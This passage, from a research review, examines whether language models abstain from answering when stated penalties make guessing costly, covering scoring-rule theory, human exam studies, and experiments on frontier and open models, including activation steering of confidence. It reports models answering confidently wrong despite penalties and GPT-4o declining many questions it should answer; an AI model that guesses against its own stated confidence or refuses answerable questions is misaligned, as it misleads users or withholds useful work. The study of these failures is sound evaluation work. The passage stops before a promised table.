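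Comparison at matched coverage doesn't require a well-calibrated confidence estimate. If the model declined four questions out of ten, the evaluator calculates the score it would have received by declining the four with the lowest-confidence answers instead. Suppose that five of the ten forced answers are right, and that two of those five are on questions the model declined. It then gets three questions right and three wrong, and at L = 3 it scores 3 − 9 = −6. If only one of the four lowest-confidence answers is right, declining those questions leaves four right and two wrong, for a score of 4 − 6 = −2. The model would therefore have scored 4 points more if it had used its confidence to choose which questions to decline.

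Both selections decline the same number of questions, so the difference between them comes from the ranking of the confidence values and not from general boldness or caution. Because that number is fixed, the comparison can't show whether four was the right number to decline. In this example it was too few, since declining all ten would have scored 0. Wang and colleagues use a related measure, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which removes the least confident answers step by step and averages the accuracy of those that remain. This measure is hard to use for comparing models of different ability because it reflects knowledge as well as ranking. A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns confidence at random would score about 0.8.

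### How penalised scores lead to the Brier score

Each of these measures depends on the evaluator's choice of thresholds. Averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives a familiar result. The derivation is simplest when a correct answer scores 1, declining scores t and an error scores 0. Let y be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose the model follows the rule exactly.

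It then answers at every threshold below its confidence c and earns y each time. At every threshold above c it declines and earns t. The average over all thresholds is

cy + (1 − c²)/2,

where the first term comes from the answers and the second from the abstentions. Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the expression can be rearranged as

1/2 + y/2 − (y − c)²/2.

The squared term is the Brier score for that question, and y/2 depends only on whether the answer is right. A model with 80% confidence averages 0.98 when it is right and 0.18 when it is wrong. So for a fixed set of answers, a model that follows the rule gets a higher score under penalised guessing, averaged over all thresholds, when its Brier score is lower.

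That condition matters for the two models at the start of this section. Averaged over all thresholds, the overconfident model earns 0.635 per question. The bold model would earn 0.68 if it used its accurate estimate, but it always answers, so it earns 0.60. The two models tie at L = 3, but over the whole range boldness lowers the average by 0.08 and overconfidence lowers it by 0.045, because the overconfident model declines to answer when the threshold is high enough. Only the overconfidence affects the Brier score.

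This is a special case of a result by Schervish (1989) in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. His method covers both proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities, and simple choices between two actions. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the connection using the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The decision depends on whether their probability of rain is above or below some cut-off. If they don't yet know which decisions they will face, they can value a probability by its average loss over all possible cut-offs, and every such average is a proper scoring rule.

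The choice of scoring rule depends on the decisions someone expects to face. Equal weight on every threshold gives the Brier score. Extra weight near 0 and 1 gives the logarithmic score, which suits decisions such as insuring a house, where the right choice may differ between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of fire. Extra weight around 50% gives the spherical score. Levinstein notes that if almost every threshold has some weight, the rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gets the best expected score. A test that states only the thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 doesn't meet this condition, because a model with 76% confidence and one with 89% would make the same decisions.

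Weighting all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally puts half the weight on penalties below 1 and only a tenth on penalties above 9. The result also changes if the evaluator averages scores that subtract a penalty L for an error instead of awarding the threshold t for an abstention. A right answer given with confidence c then averages c, and a wrong one averages c + ln(1 − c), which falls without limit as c approaches 100%. This is still a proper scoring rule, but one confident error can outweigh any number of correct answers.

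### Why calibration error says little about guessing

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy and describes it as loosely indicative of hallucination. Most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues reviewed the benchmark. Their two earlier counterexamples show the problem with treating calibration error as a sign of hallucination. If both models report 0% confidence in every answer, the one that is always wrong has no calibration error and the one that is always right has the maximum.

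If both models follow the scoring rule, they decline every question at every threshold above zero. Each then averages 1/2 in the calculation above, the same as a model that never answers. If both ignore the rule and answer everything, one gets every question wrong and the other gets every question right. Following or ignoring the rule doesn't change either model's calibration error, because that measure compares confidence with correctness regardless of whether the model would have withheld the answer. Kalai and colleagues add that withholding a doubtful answer may be better than showing it with low confidence, since some users disregard such warnings.

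Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The overconfident model gives 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while the underconfident model gives 60% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Both have a calibration error of 0.3, although the first answers too often and the second too rarely. The bold and risk-averse models both have an error of zero.

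### Risk aversion in exams

Researchers have studied the same problem in people for decades. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) showed that under the classic correction for guessing, anyone who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering. But test-takers may have other goals or judge their own uncertainty badly, and Budescu and Bar-Hillel found it very hard to write adequate instructions for them. They recommended counting only right answers, which discourages omissions and makes scores less dependent on motivation.

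The experiment in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2012) separates the possible causes. Participants first took a test of 20 history questions, on which they could skip questions. They then accepted or refused 20 gambles, each designed to resemble answering a question with the same chance of being right. Finally, they had to answer all 20 questions again and estimate their chance of being right on each, and they were paid for accurate estimates. The stages measured each participant's willingness to guess, attitude to risk, knowledge and confidence.

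In the experiment in Baldiga's *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, nobody skipped a question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women 2.84, although answering raised the expected score of anyone who was more than 20% sure. Men and women did equally well when they had to answer, and they were equally confident. Baldiga reports in the published version that risk preferences explained less than half of the gap. Neither the gambles used to measure those preferences nor the confidence estimates accounted for the rest.

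In a German university exam, Karle, Engelmann and Peitz (2019), in *Student Performance and Loss Aversion*, found that students' choices between lotteries predicted how many questions they left blank three months later. The data covered more than 650 students. The useful predictor was loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A separate estimate of risk aversion from the same lotteries predicted nothing. (Baldiga's gambles offered both gains and losses, so they may have measured loss aversion too.)

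Loss aversion raises the confidence someone needs before answering. If they weigh losses a times as heavily as equal gains, the penalty L acts like aL, and the threshold becomes aL/(1 + aL). The exam gave 3 points for a right answer, 1 for a blank and 0 for an error, which is equivalent to L = 1/2 and a threshold of one third. A student who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains needs to be 50% sure. The model that treated penalties as a sixth of their stated size has a = 1/6, which lowers its threshold.

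Students who were more loss-averse also got lower marks. Some of this may reflect ability, which Karle and colleagues could measure only with a short reasoning test. The evidence that loss aversion itself lowered marks was clearest among students whose main subject was neither business nor economics. Karle and colleagues also discuss an exam studied by Funk and Perrone in which women guessed less than men under a penalty and benefited from doing so. The students may have underestimated how hard the questions were, in which case caution would have offset overconfidence.

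Attitudes to risk may have a modest effect on marks. *Hit or miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2022) estimated these attitudes from results in the Turkish university entrance exam. Women and high-ability candidates were significantly more risk-averse, but this made little difference to scores.

*On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the earlier claim, that penalising errors and rewarding abstentions create the same incentives, holds only for test-takers who are neutral towards risk. At t = 0.75, scores span 4 points in the penalty version and 1 point in the reward version, and only the penalty version includes a score that looks like a loss. So if a language model behaves differently under the two versions, the wording may have changed its decision rule without changing its confidence.

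### What lotteries can show about language models

A lottery with stated odds seems a good way to isolate a model's decision rule, because the model doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. After each choice they kept the gamble the model picked and replaced the other, then mapped the model's preferences from the gambles that survived most often. They also asked the model what guaranteed sum it would accept in place of each gamble. Someone who would take $40 instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing is risk-averse, because the gamble is worth $50 on average. Asking for sums produced a noticeably coarser map, so even a model's attitude to plain lotteries depends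 partly on how researchers ask about it.

Zhu and colleagues then found patterns in the model's internal activations that corresponded to these preferences. Adding such a pattern while the model ran made it more willing to take risks in choices such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000, and subtracting it made the model less willing. The intervention also changed how the model rated the danger of real activities and what it wrote about risk. They did not test whether it changed the model's readiness to answer factual questions under a penalty. Such a test would be informative if it also measured the model's confidence and its accuracy when forced to answer every question. If the model answered more questions while both measures stayed the same, the intervention would have made it bolder, but if its confidence also rose, it would again be unclear why it answered more.

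Without such a test, a model's choices on gambles are weak evidence about its guessing. In Baldiga's experiment, choices on gambles designed to match the test questions still explained less than half of the difference in skipping. A language model can also fail in another way, because on a factual question it must produce a probability itself and then use it. Moon cites work by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models made better choices when the decision to answer was posed on its own, or when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Apparently, a model can do the calculations for a gamble and still not apply them while answering a question.

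Moon's own probe is closer to the real decision. Moon shows a model one of its earlier answers, states the probability that the answer is correct, adds the scoring rule and asks whether to give the answer or abstain. At stated probabilities from 60% to 85%, a model that follows the rule should give the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. Moon measured how far the tendency to answer fell between those thresholds, then subtracted any fall at probabilities where the rule prescribes the same action at both thresholds. The 12 small models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

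Poor confidence estimates can't easily explain this result because the prompt supplied the probability, although a model might have ignored it and relied on its own view of the answer. A model can also score low because its response changes gradually instead of switching sharply. But Moon calculates that a model with the right thresholds and a fairly gradual response would still score 0.22, about six times the models' average.

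## Whether models answer less when the stated penalty rises

The simplest way to test whether a model takes account of the penalty is to ask it the same questions at several stated values of L. As L rises, how many more questions it should decline depends on how likely it is to be right. If its chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it should decline half the questions at L = 1, three-quarters at L = 3 and 99% at L = 100. If it has a 97% chance of being right on every question, it is right to keep answering them all until L passes about 32.

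Three groups of researchers have run this test on large commercial and open models. Two found that models answered hardly less often when the penalty rose. The third found a clear drop in how often they answered, but it was too small to keep any model's score above zero at high penalties.

### Near-zero abstention at penalties up to 100

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school maths problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The prompt included the penalty for a wrong answer, the option to abstain, and an instruction to maximise the expected score. The penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100, and a control run had none.

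The models typically declined to answer fewer than 1% of the questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and neither figure changed much as the penalty rose from L = 1 to L = 100. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others, and some became less accurate at higher penalties. Some replies mentioned the penalty or discussed the model's uncertainty, but this rarely led the model to decline.

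How much a model loses by answering nearly everything depends on the penalty. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 90 right scores 80 at L = 1 and 40 at L = 5, far better than the 0 it would get by declining them all. Answering nearly everything is reasonable at these penalties, though the model could still gain by declining the questions it is least sure of. The same answers score −160 at L = 25 and −910 at L = 100. At those penalties, an answer is worth giving only if it is at least 96% or 99% likely to be right, so the scoring rule doesn't justify answering everything with a 10% error rate.

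Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer. They also argue that the prompt format can't be the main cause because the pattern appeared across so many models and penalties, but a weakness in the shared instructions could affect every model. Prompts can also greatly change how readily a model guesses. An instruction to guess made GPT-5-mini answer nearly every SimpleQA question. However, that instruction encouraged answering, which training on accuracy also rewards, so a weaker claim may be right, that prompts can increase guessing more easily than they can reduce it.

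### Flat confidence and flat abstention

In the RiskEval tests, Wang and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence. They tested ten models, including smaller commercial models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from GSM8K, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. For GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam, they used a fixed set of 128 questions at each penalty, up to a penalty of 100.

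The prompt described the model as a careful expert test-taker and listed the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. The model had to give its "best answer" and a numerical confidence. The prompt didn't include the confidence threshold for answering, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 10 calls for confidence above 91%. A separate model call extracted the confidence and the decision to answer or abstain from each reply, and another marked the answer.

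Average stated confidence barely moved as the penalty rose, which is desirable because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be correct. The paper's appendix says this too, although its abstract presents the result as a lack of cost-awareness. The models' failing was that they also hardly changed how often they abstained. A change of a few percentage points could go undetected in a sample of 128 questions, but the models' stated confidence warranted a much larger one. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's decisions on Humanity's Last Exam agreed with its stated confidence only 15% of the time at penalties of 10 and above.

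Agreement between confidence and decisions was high up to L = 5 and then dropped abruptly. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift into unstable behaviour, but it can be explained more simply by models answering in the same way as the penalty rises. On Humanity's Last Exam, eight of the ten models had an average stated confidence between 76% and 94%, and the confidence threshold for answering passes through that range as L goes from about 3 to 16. A model that keeps answering will therefore follow the rule at low penalties and break it at high ones.

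A model whose abstention rate doesn't change with the penalty may still decline some questions. At penalties (L) of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 67%, with a calibration error of 0.58, so only about a tenth of its answers were right. If it had answered everything, its score divided by 1 + L would have been between about −0.8 and −0.9. It was −0.54, which implies that the model declined roughly a third of the questions. If its abstention rate was as flat as Wang and colleagues report, it must also have declined about a third when the penalty was close to zero.

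As a remedy, Wang and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident enough. Abstention, regret and policy consistency barely changed. However, the longer prompt still asked for the model's best answer, which discourages abstaining.

### Did the models know they were likely to be wrong?

Wang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models often have information about their own uncertainty but fail to use it when deciding whether to answer. To test this, they calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence. The table gives the range across the ten models at penalties of 10 and above, with scores divided by 1 + L as before.

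| | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.47 to 0.85 | 0.07 to 0.51 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Actual score | −0.86 to −0.52 | −0.59 to −0.06 | −0.11 to 0.02 |
| Score with the threshold applied | −0.46 to −0.004 | −0.15 to 0.007 | −0.10 to 0.03 |
| Models above zero, actual | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Models above zero, threshold applied | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

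On Humanity's Last Exam, applying the threshold raised every model's score, by between 0.31 and 0.69. This shows that the models answered too often, but it's weak evidence that their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Withholding every answer would have scored 0, which is higher than any of the ten models scored even with the threshold. Confidence is useful here only if the answers that pass the threshold are right often enough to earn points, and they weren't for any model.

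Poorly calibrated confidence therefore also contributed to the losses, by an amount that varied between models. Applying the threshold would have removed about 95% of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's loss but only 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 85% and had a calibration error of 0.73. Much of its loss came from wrong answers given with very high confidence, and using that confidence better could not have prevented them.

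The interpretation works better on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5-mini had a fairly good estimate of its accuracy but didn't use it. Its stated confidence averaged 86%, with a calibration error of only 0.09, but its decisions agreed with the threshold just 16% of the time. Applying the threshold would have raised its score from −0.181 to 0.007. That is still tiny, but the maximum on this scale is only 0.09 at L = 10 and 0.01 at L = 100.

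GPT-5-nano had the opposite problem on GSM8K, where it was right on about 97% of its answers but stated an average confidence of 81%. Applying the threshold to its stated confidence would have withheld many correct answers, lowering its score slightly from 0.005 to 0.002.

In some combinations of model and benchmark, the model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but the model doesn't use it to decide whether to answer. On the hardest questions, where high penalties lower scores the most, many models' confidence was too unreliable to prevent heavy losses even if they had acted on it.

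### Four frontier models that did respond

Kalai and colleagues got a different result when they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. In a line added to each question, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, and said that abstaining would earn a fraction t of the credit for a correct answer. They set t to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They collected two replies per question and averaged the results.

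Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the threshold rose in all but one case. The published scores also let us estimate how much the models changed. Without a penalty rule in the prompt, Grok 4 got 49 questions right and 47 wrong out of 100. The same replies would have scored 49 − 9 × 47 = −374 at L = 9, where each wrong answer loses 9 points. With the rule in the prompt, Grok 4 scored −119.

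| Model | Score at L = 9 with replies given without a rule | Actual score at L = 9 | Declined without a rule | Declined at L = 9, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −181 | −150 | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | −347 | −134 | 7% | 30% |
| Grok 4 | −374 | −119 | 4% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −233 | −101 | 33% | 38% |

The first column of scores is accurate to within about 9 points because it comes from rounded figures. The last column is a minimum because it assumes that a model gets no more questions right at L = 9 than when the prompt tells it always to guess. If the model gets fewer right, it declined more often than the column shows.

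GPT-5 and Grok 4 changed the most. Both answered nearly everything when the prompt had no rule and declined at least three questions in ten at the highest penalty. Gemini 3 Pro may have changed very little. Claude Opus 4.5 already declined a third of the questions without being asked, so the minimum of 38% is weak evidence that it responded to the penalty, but its score improved by more than half.

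The score curves suggest that models abstain more partly because of the size of the stated penalty, and not simply because the prompt mentions abstention. The curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 flattened as the penalty rose, and Grok 4's flattened slightly. For each extra point of penalty, GPT-5's score fell by about 25 points between L = 1 and L = 3, but by only 17 between L = 3 and L = 9.

Although the models answered less often as the penalty rose, every model scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so all of them would have done better by never answering.

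Two details complicate comparisons between the four models. The article lists GPT-5, but the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost, so the results may be from GPT-5.2. The guide also says that running Claude Opus 4.5 cost $154, compared with $690 to $950 for each of the others. Kalai and colleagues attribute the high total cost to the models' reasoning, so Claude, on its default settings, probably reasoned much less than the others.

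### What a consistency check adds

Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to see whether a stated rule would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. Their method, a consistency check, withholds an answer when the model's two attempts at a question disagree. The idea is that a model that has to guess will often guess differently the second time.

The table shows scores per 100 questions with and without the check. "Closed" means the prompt contained no scoring rule, and "open" means it did.

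| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 71 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 61 | 52 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 42 | 28 | 51 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 49 | 22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 36 | 21 | 51 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 46 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 34 | 14 | 47 | 17 |

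When the prompt had no rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. With an open rubric, checking raised every model's score at all four penalties. At a penalty of zero, the gain was 1 or 2 points and came from a different check, which picks the better of the two answers. Kalai and colleagues used this check because the prompt forbids abstention at that penalty, and the open rubric allowed the system to switch methods.

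The check also helps show whether models have information about their mistakes that they fail to use. At L = 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 with the rule alone and 52 with the check alone, while GPT-5 scored 18 and 28. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same with either. Based on the same figures, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored about 34 at L = 3 with the check alone, accurate to within about 3 points, whereas it scored −5 with the rule alone.

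For Gemini 3 Pro at least, comparing two of its answers for disagreement caught many errors that an instruction to abstain when unsure did not prevent. This supports Wang and colleagues' view without relying on stated confidence. But the check misses any mistake a model makes twice, and it left about 20 of Claude Opus 4.5's original 30 errors per 100 questions. At L = 3, Claude would have scored about −26 with the check alone, slightly worse than the −20 it scored with the rule alone.

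### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments use different questions, wording and models, and no single study varies all three. Researchers have separately tested only some of the possible explanations.

A model that is right 95% of the time on every question should keep answering until the penalty L reaches 19. Abstention that stays flat as the penalty rises is therefore mostly harmless for a strong model on GSM8K, where nine of the ten RiskEval models still averaged slightly above zero over the high penalties. But abstention was also flat when Wang and colleagues used the same models and prompt on Humanity's Last Exam, where most answers were wrong, so easy questions can't explain the result there.

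A range of penalties can also be too low to require a response. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) describes a test in which a correct answer earns 4 points and a wrong one costs 0.5, 1 or 2. Dividing by 4 gives L = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, with thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that believed it had a 40% chance should answer at all three. (The test removes the correct option without telling the model, so abstaining is always the better choice, but the scoring rule alone doesn't reveal this.)

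**Penalties and rewards.** Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for an error, while Kalai and colleagues told them the reward for abstaining. The evidence doesn't suggest that this difference explains the conflict. Kalai and colleagues ran a small test with penalties in place of rewards and report similar performance, but give no figures. Moon compared the two wordings on 12 small open models at t = 0.75 and found abstention rates of 24% with penalties and 20% with rewards. Penalties can also change how often models answer. In work by Wu and colleagues that Moon cites, frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, though not as much as the scoring rule required.

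*I-CALM* (2026) seems to point the other way. It studies prompts that combine stated payoffs, a request for confidence and guidance on when to abstain. In Moon's summary, the models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. But changing either number also changes the threshold for answering. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns a points and an error loses L points, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is greater than (a + L)/(1 + L). Starting from a = 0 and L = 1, where the threshold is 50%, raising a to 0.5 or raising L to 3 moves it to 75%. A fair comparison of wording has to match the thresholds, not just the size of the numbers.

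Kalai and colleagues gave the model a confidence threshold and told it to abstain below that point, while Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty. A model that doesn't convert "errors cost 10 points" into "be at least 91% sure" might answer too often for that reason alone. This difference could be important, but none of these experiments isolates its effect in a frontier model. The penalty wording that Kalai and colleagues suggest also states the threshold, so their small test may not settle the matter. Stating the threshold doesn't guarantee good decisions. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, yet GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

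**Reasoning and recall.** SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, while GSM8K and many questions in GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam require the model to work something out. A model may find it easier to notice that it doesn't remember a date than that its calculation contains an error. Testing this would require giving the same models the same rule on both kinds of question, which none of these experiments did for the models that responded on SimpleQA. Moon's results show that models don't always abstain more as the threshold rises, even on recall questions. The 12 small models answered short factual questions under the same rule as the frontier models, and their average abstention rate fell from 24% at t = 0.5 to 19% at t = 0.9. The rate was 4% with no rule, so mentioning abstention had an effect, but raising the threshold didn't increase abstention further.

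Differences between the models are the explanation with the most direct support. Moon gave four of the small models the frontier models' rule on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. All four scored below zero at t = 0.75 and 0.9, as the frontier models did, but unlike the frontier models, none abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. The questions and the rule were nearly the same, so the difference probably lies in the models or in how Moon ran them. For example, Moon limited replies to 256 tokens, while the frontier models could reason at length. Also, 200 questions are too few to detect a small rise in abstention.

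Size alone doesn't seem to make models answer less as the penalty rises. Moon also tested eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, their abstention rates changed by between −3 and +6 percentage points. One of them, OLMo 2 32B, did well at L = 3, scoring about +33 per 100 questions, but it didn't become more cautious as the threshold rose. It declined 40% of questions at t = 0.5 and 37% at t = 0.9.

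Training in lengthy reasoning isn't enough either, since the reasoning models in the first two experiments were as unresponsive to the penalty as the others. The RiskEval and SimpleQA experiments have no model in common. RiskEval used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash, while Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment used the larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Running each experiment with the other's models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

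Such a test would also need newer models. The newest frontier models in the RiskEval and SimpleQA experiments date from late 2025. Moon's study, from November 2026, repeats the SimpleQA rule but covers only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The rise in abstention on SimpleQA was therefore measured in four models from one generation, and it is still unknown whether frontier models released since mid-2026 respond more strongly.

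## Whether decisions follow the model's own confidence

A model can ignore a rising penalty and still decline the questions it is least sure of. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this by measuring their confidence before offering the option to decline, so that the option couldn't influence the measurement. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three open models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B.

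The experiment has four phases. In the first, Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice, and each model had to pick one of four options, only one of which was correct. They took the probability the model assigned to its chosen option as its confidence. These raw probabilities matched accuracy poorly, so the researchers rescaled them using a separate set of 1,000 questions. GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time, and its rescaled confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.75).

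### Free abstention and the implicit threshold

In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, about five points higher than when it had to answer everything. If it had abstained on the same number at random, it would have got about 27.6% of all the questions right, so choosing which ones to abstain on gained it only 2 or 3 correct answers per 100 questions.

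To see what determined these choices, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

chance of declining = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = β₀ + β_C × c + β_D × d.

Here c is the confidence from the first phase, and d is the share of 20 repeated runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, so a higher d means an easier question. The β values are the weights that best fit the decisions. When x is 0, the model is equally likely to answer or decline. The confidence at which this happens is the implicit threshold:

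implicit threshold = −(β₀ + β_D × d)/β_C.

The policy temperature, 1/|β_C|, measures how gradually the model switches from declining to answering as its confidence rises. At a temperature close to 0, the model declines every question below the implicit threshold and answers every question above it. At a high temperature, it is about equally likely to answer or decline over a wide range of confidence.

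For DeepSeek, β₀ is 4.364, β_C is −5.461 and β_D is −0.481. On a question of average difficulty, where d is about 0.65, the implicit threshold is (4.364 − 0.313)/5.461, or 74%. The policy temperature is 1/5.461, or about 18 percentage points. The fitted model therefore declines such a question 68% of the time at 60% confidence and 30% of the time at 90% confidence. A model that applied a 74% threshold exactly would always decline at 60% confidence and never at 90%.

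The implicit confidence threshold was 77% for GPT-4o, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. The prompt mentioned no penalty, but these thresholds would suit penalties of about 3.3, 2.1 and 0.6. GPT-4o's figure is uncertain because the coefficients from a simpler fit, which uses only confidence, give a threshold of 56%.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's decisions to answer or decline much better than the alternatives. Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with question difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's topic and wording. A change of one standard deviation in confidence had about ten times the effect of the same change in any alternative. But confidence alone reduced the prediction error (log loss) by only 11% compared with assuming the same chance of declining on every question, so most of the variation in the decisions remained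 unexplained.

The implicit thresholds are also hard to generalise because of the prompt, which included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". A model might therefore have abstained because it assessed all four options as wrong, and a different prompt could produce a different threshold. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions even with this warning. The finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstained often enough to study.

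### Changing the confidence signal inside Gemma

To test whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it, Kumaran and colleagues tried to change Gemma's confidence directly in the third phase. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it did so less strongly. They subtracted the average internal activations for the second group from those for the first, then added or subtracted the difference on new questions, much as Zhu and colleagues did with risk preferences.

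Without any intervention, Gemma declined to answer about 28% of the 500 test questions. It declined 66.5% at the strongest setting meant to lower its confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting meant to raise it. Accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% at the first setting to 53.7% at the second, so the intervention changed how often Gemma answered far more than how accurate its answers were. If its answers to the other questions stayed the same, about half of the extra answers were right.

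Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how the intervention worked. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how often Gemma declined at a given level of confidence. They concluded that the intervention worked mainly by changing confidence and left the decision rule largely unchanged.

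That conclusion is less certain than the change in abstention itself. The measure of "confidence" in the mediation analysis includes the probability of the abstention option, and a model that always picks its most probable option abstains exactly when abstention is most probable. A large share of the effect was therefore almost certain to pass through this measure. The activation pattern has a similar problem, because the researchers chose the questions partly by the probability Gemma assigned to abstaining. The pattern may represent a readiness to answer as much as a belief about being right.

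A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), partly answers this objection. It used a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, and took the activation pattern from a stage before the prompt mentioned abstention. The pattern was the difference in activations between answers that the model rated highly and answers that it rated poorly, after removing the part shared with a pattern based on token probabilities. Using this pattern to push Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it withhold more answers. Pushing it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it already withheld only about 15% of answers. This is better evidence that something measurable before the decision influences it, though it comes from one model and 200 test questions.

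### What happens when the prompt states a threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues prompted the models to estimate their chance of being right without writing it down, and to answer only if it was above a stated threshold. Otherwise, the models were to choose an option that meant asking an "oracle" model for advice. The researchers varied the threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

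All four models declined more often as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold and the confidence from the first phase had effects of similar size when measured in standard deviations. The fitted model also gives the stated threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline:

even point = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, in percentage points.

A model that followed the instruction would have an even point equal to its confidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, its even point was about 46%. It was therefore more likely to decline than answer at stated thresholds above about 46%, although it should have answered at thresholds up to 80%.

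Kumaran and colleagues interpret the figure of 1.80 as GPT-4o giving its own confidence nearly twice the weight of the stated threshold. Rearranging the equation gives GPT-4o's working threshold, the confidence above which it was more likely to answer than decline, as (stated threshold + 97.6)/1.80. That is 54% when the stated threshold is 0, 82% when it is 50%, and 104% when it is 90%. The working threshold started far too high and rose by only 0.56 points for each point added to the stated threshold.

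Moon noted that GPT-4o abstained 47% of the time at a threshold of 10%. This is especially hard to justify, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The offer of advice from an oracle may have encouraged the model to abstain, since asking someone who knows the answer usually sounds sensible.

GPT-4o may have been too cautious, or its own confidence estimate may have been lower than the researchers' rescaled figure. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models may treat errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions, but the fitted equation is consistent with either explanation.

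The other models responded differently. In the table, "scale" is the number that multiplies confidence in the equation for the even point. The last column, calculated from the policy temperature, gives the largest possible increase in the chance of declining any one question when the stated threshold rises from 50% to 90%.

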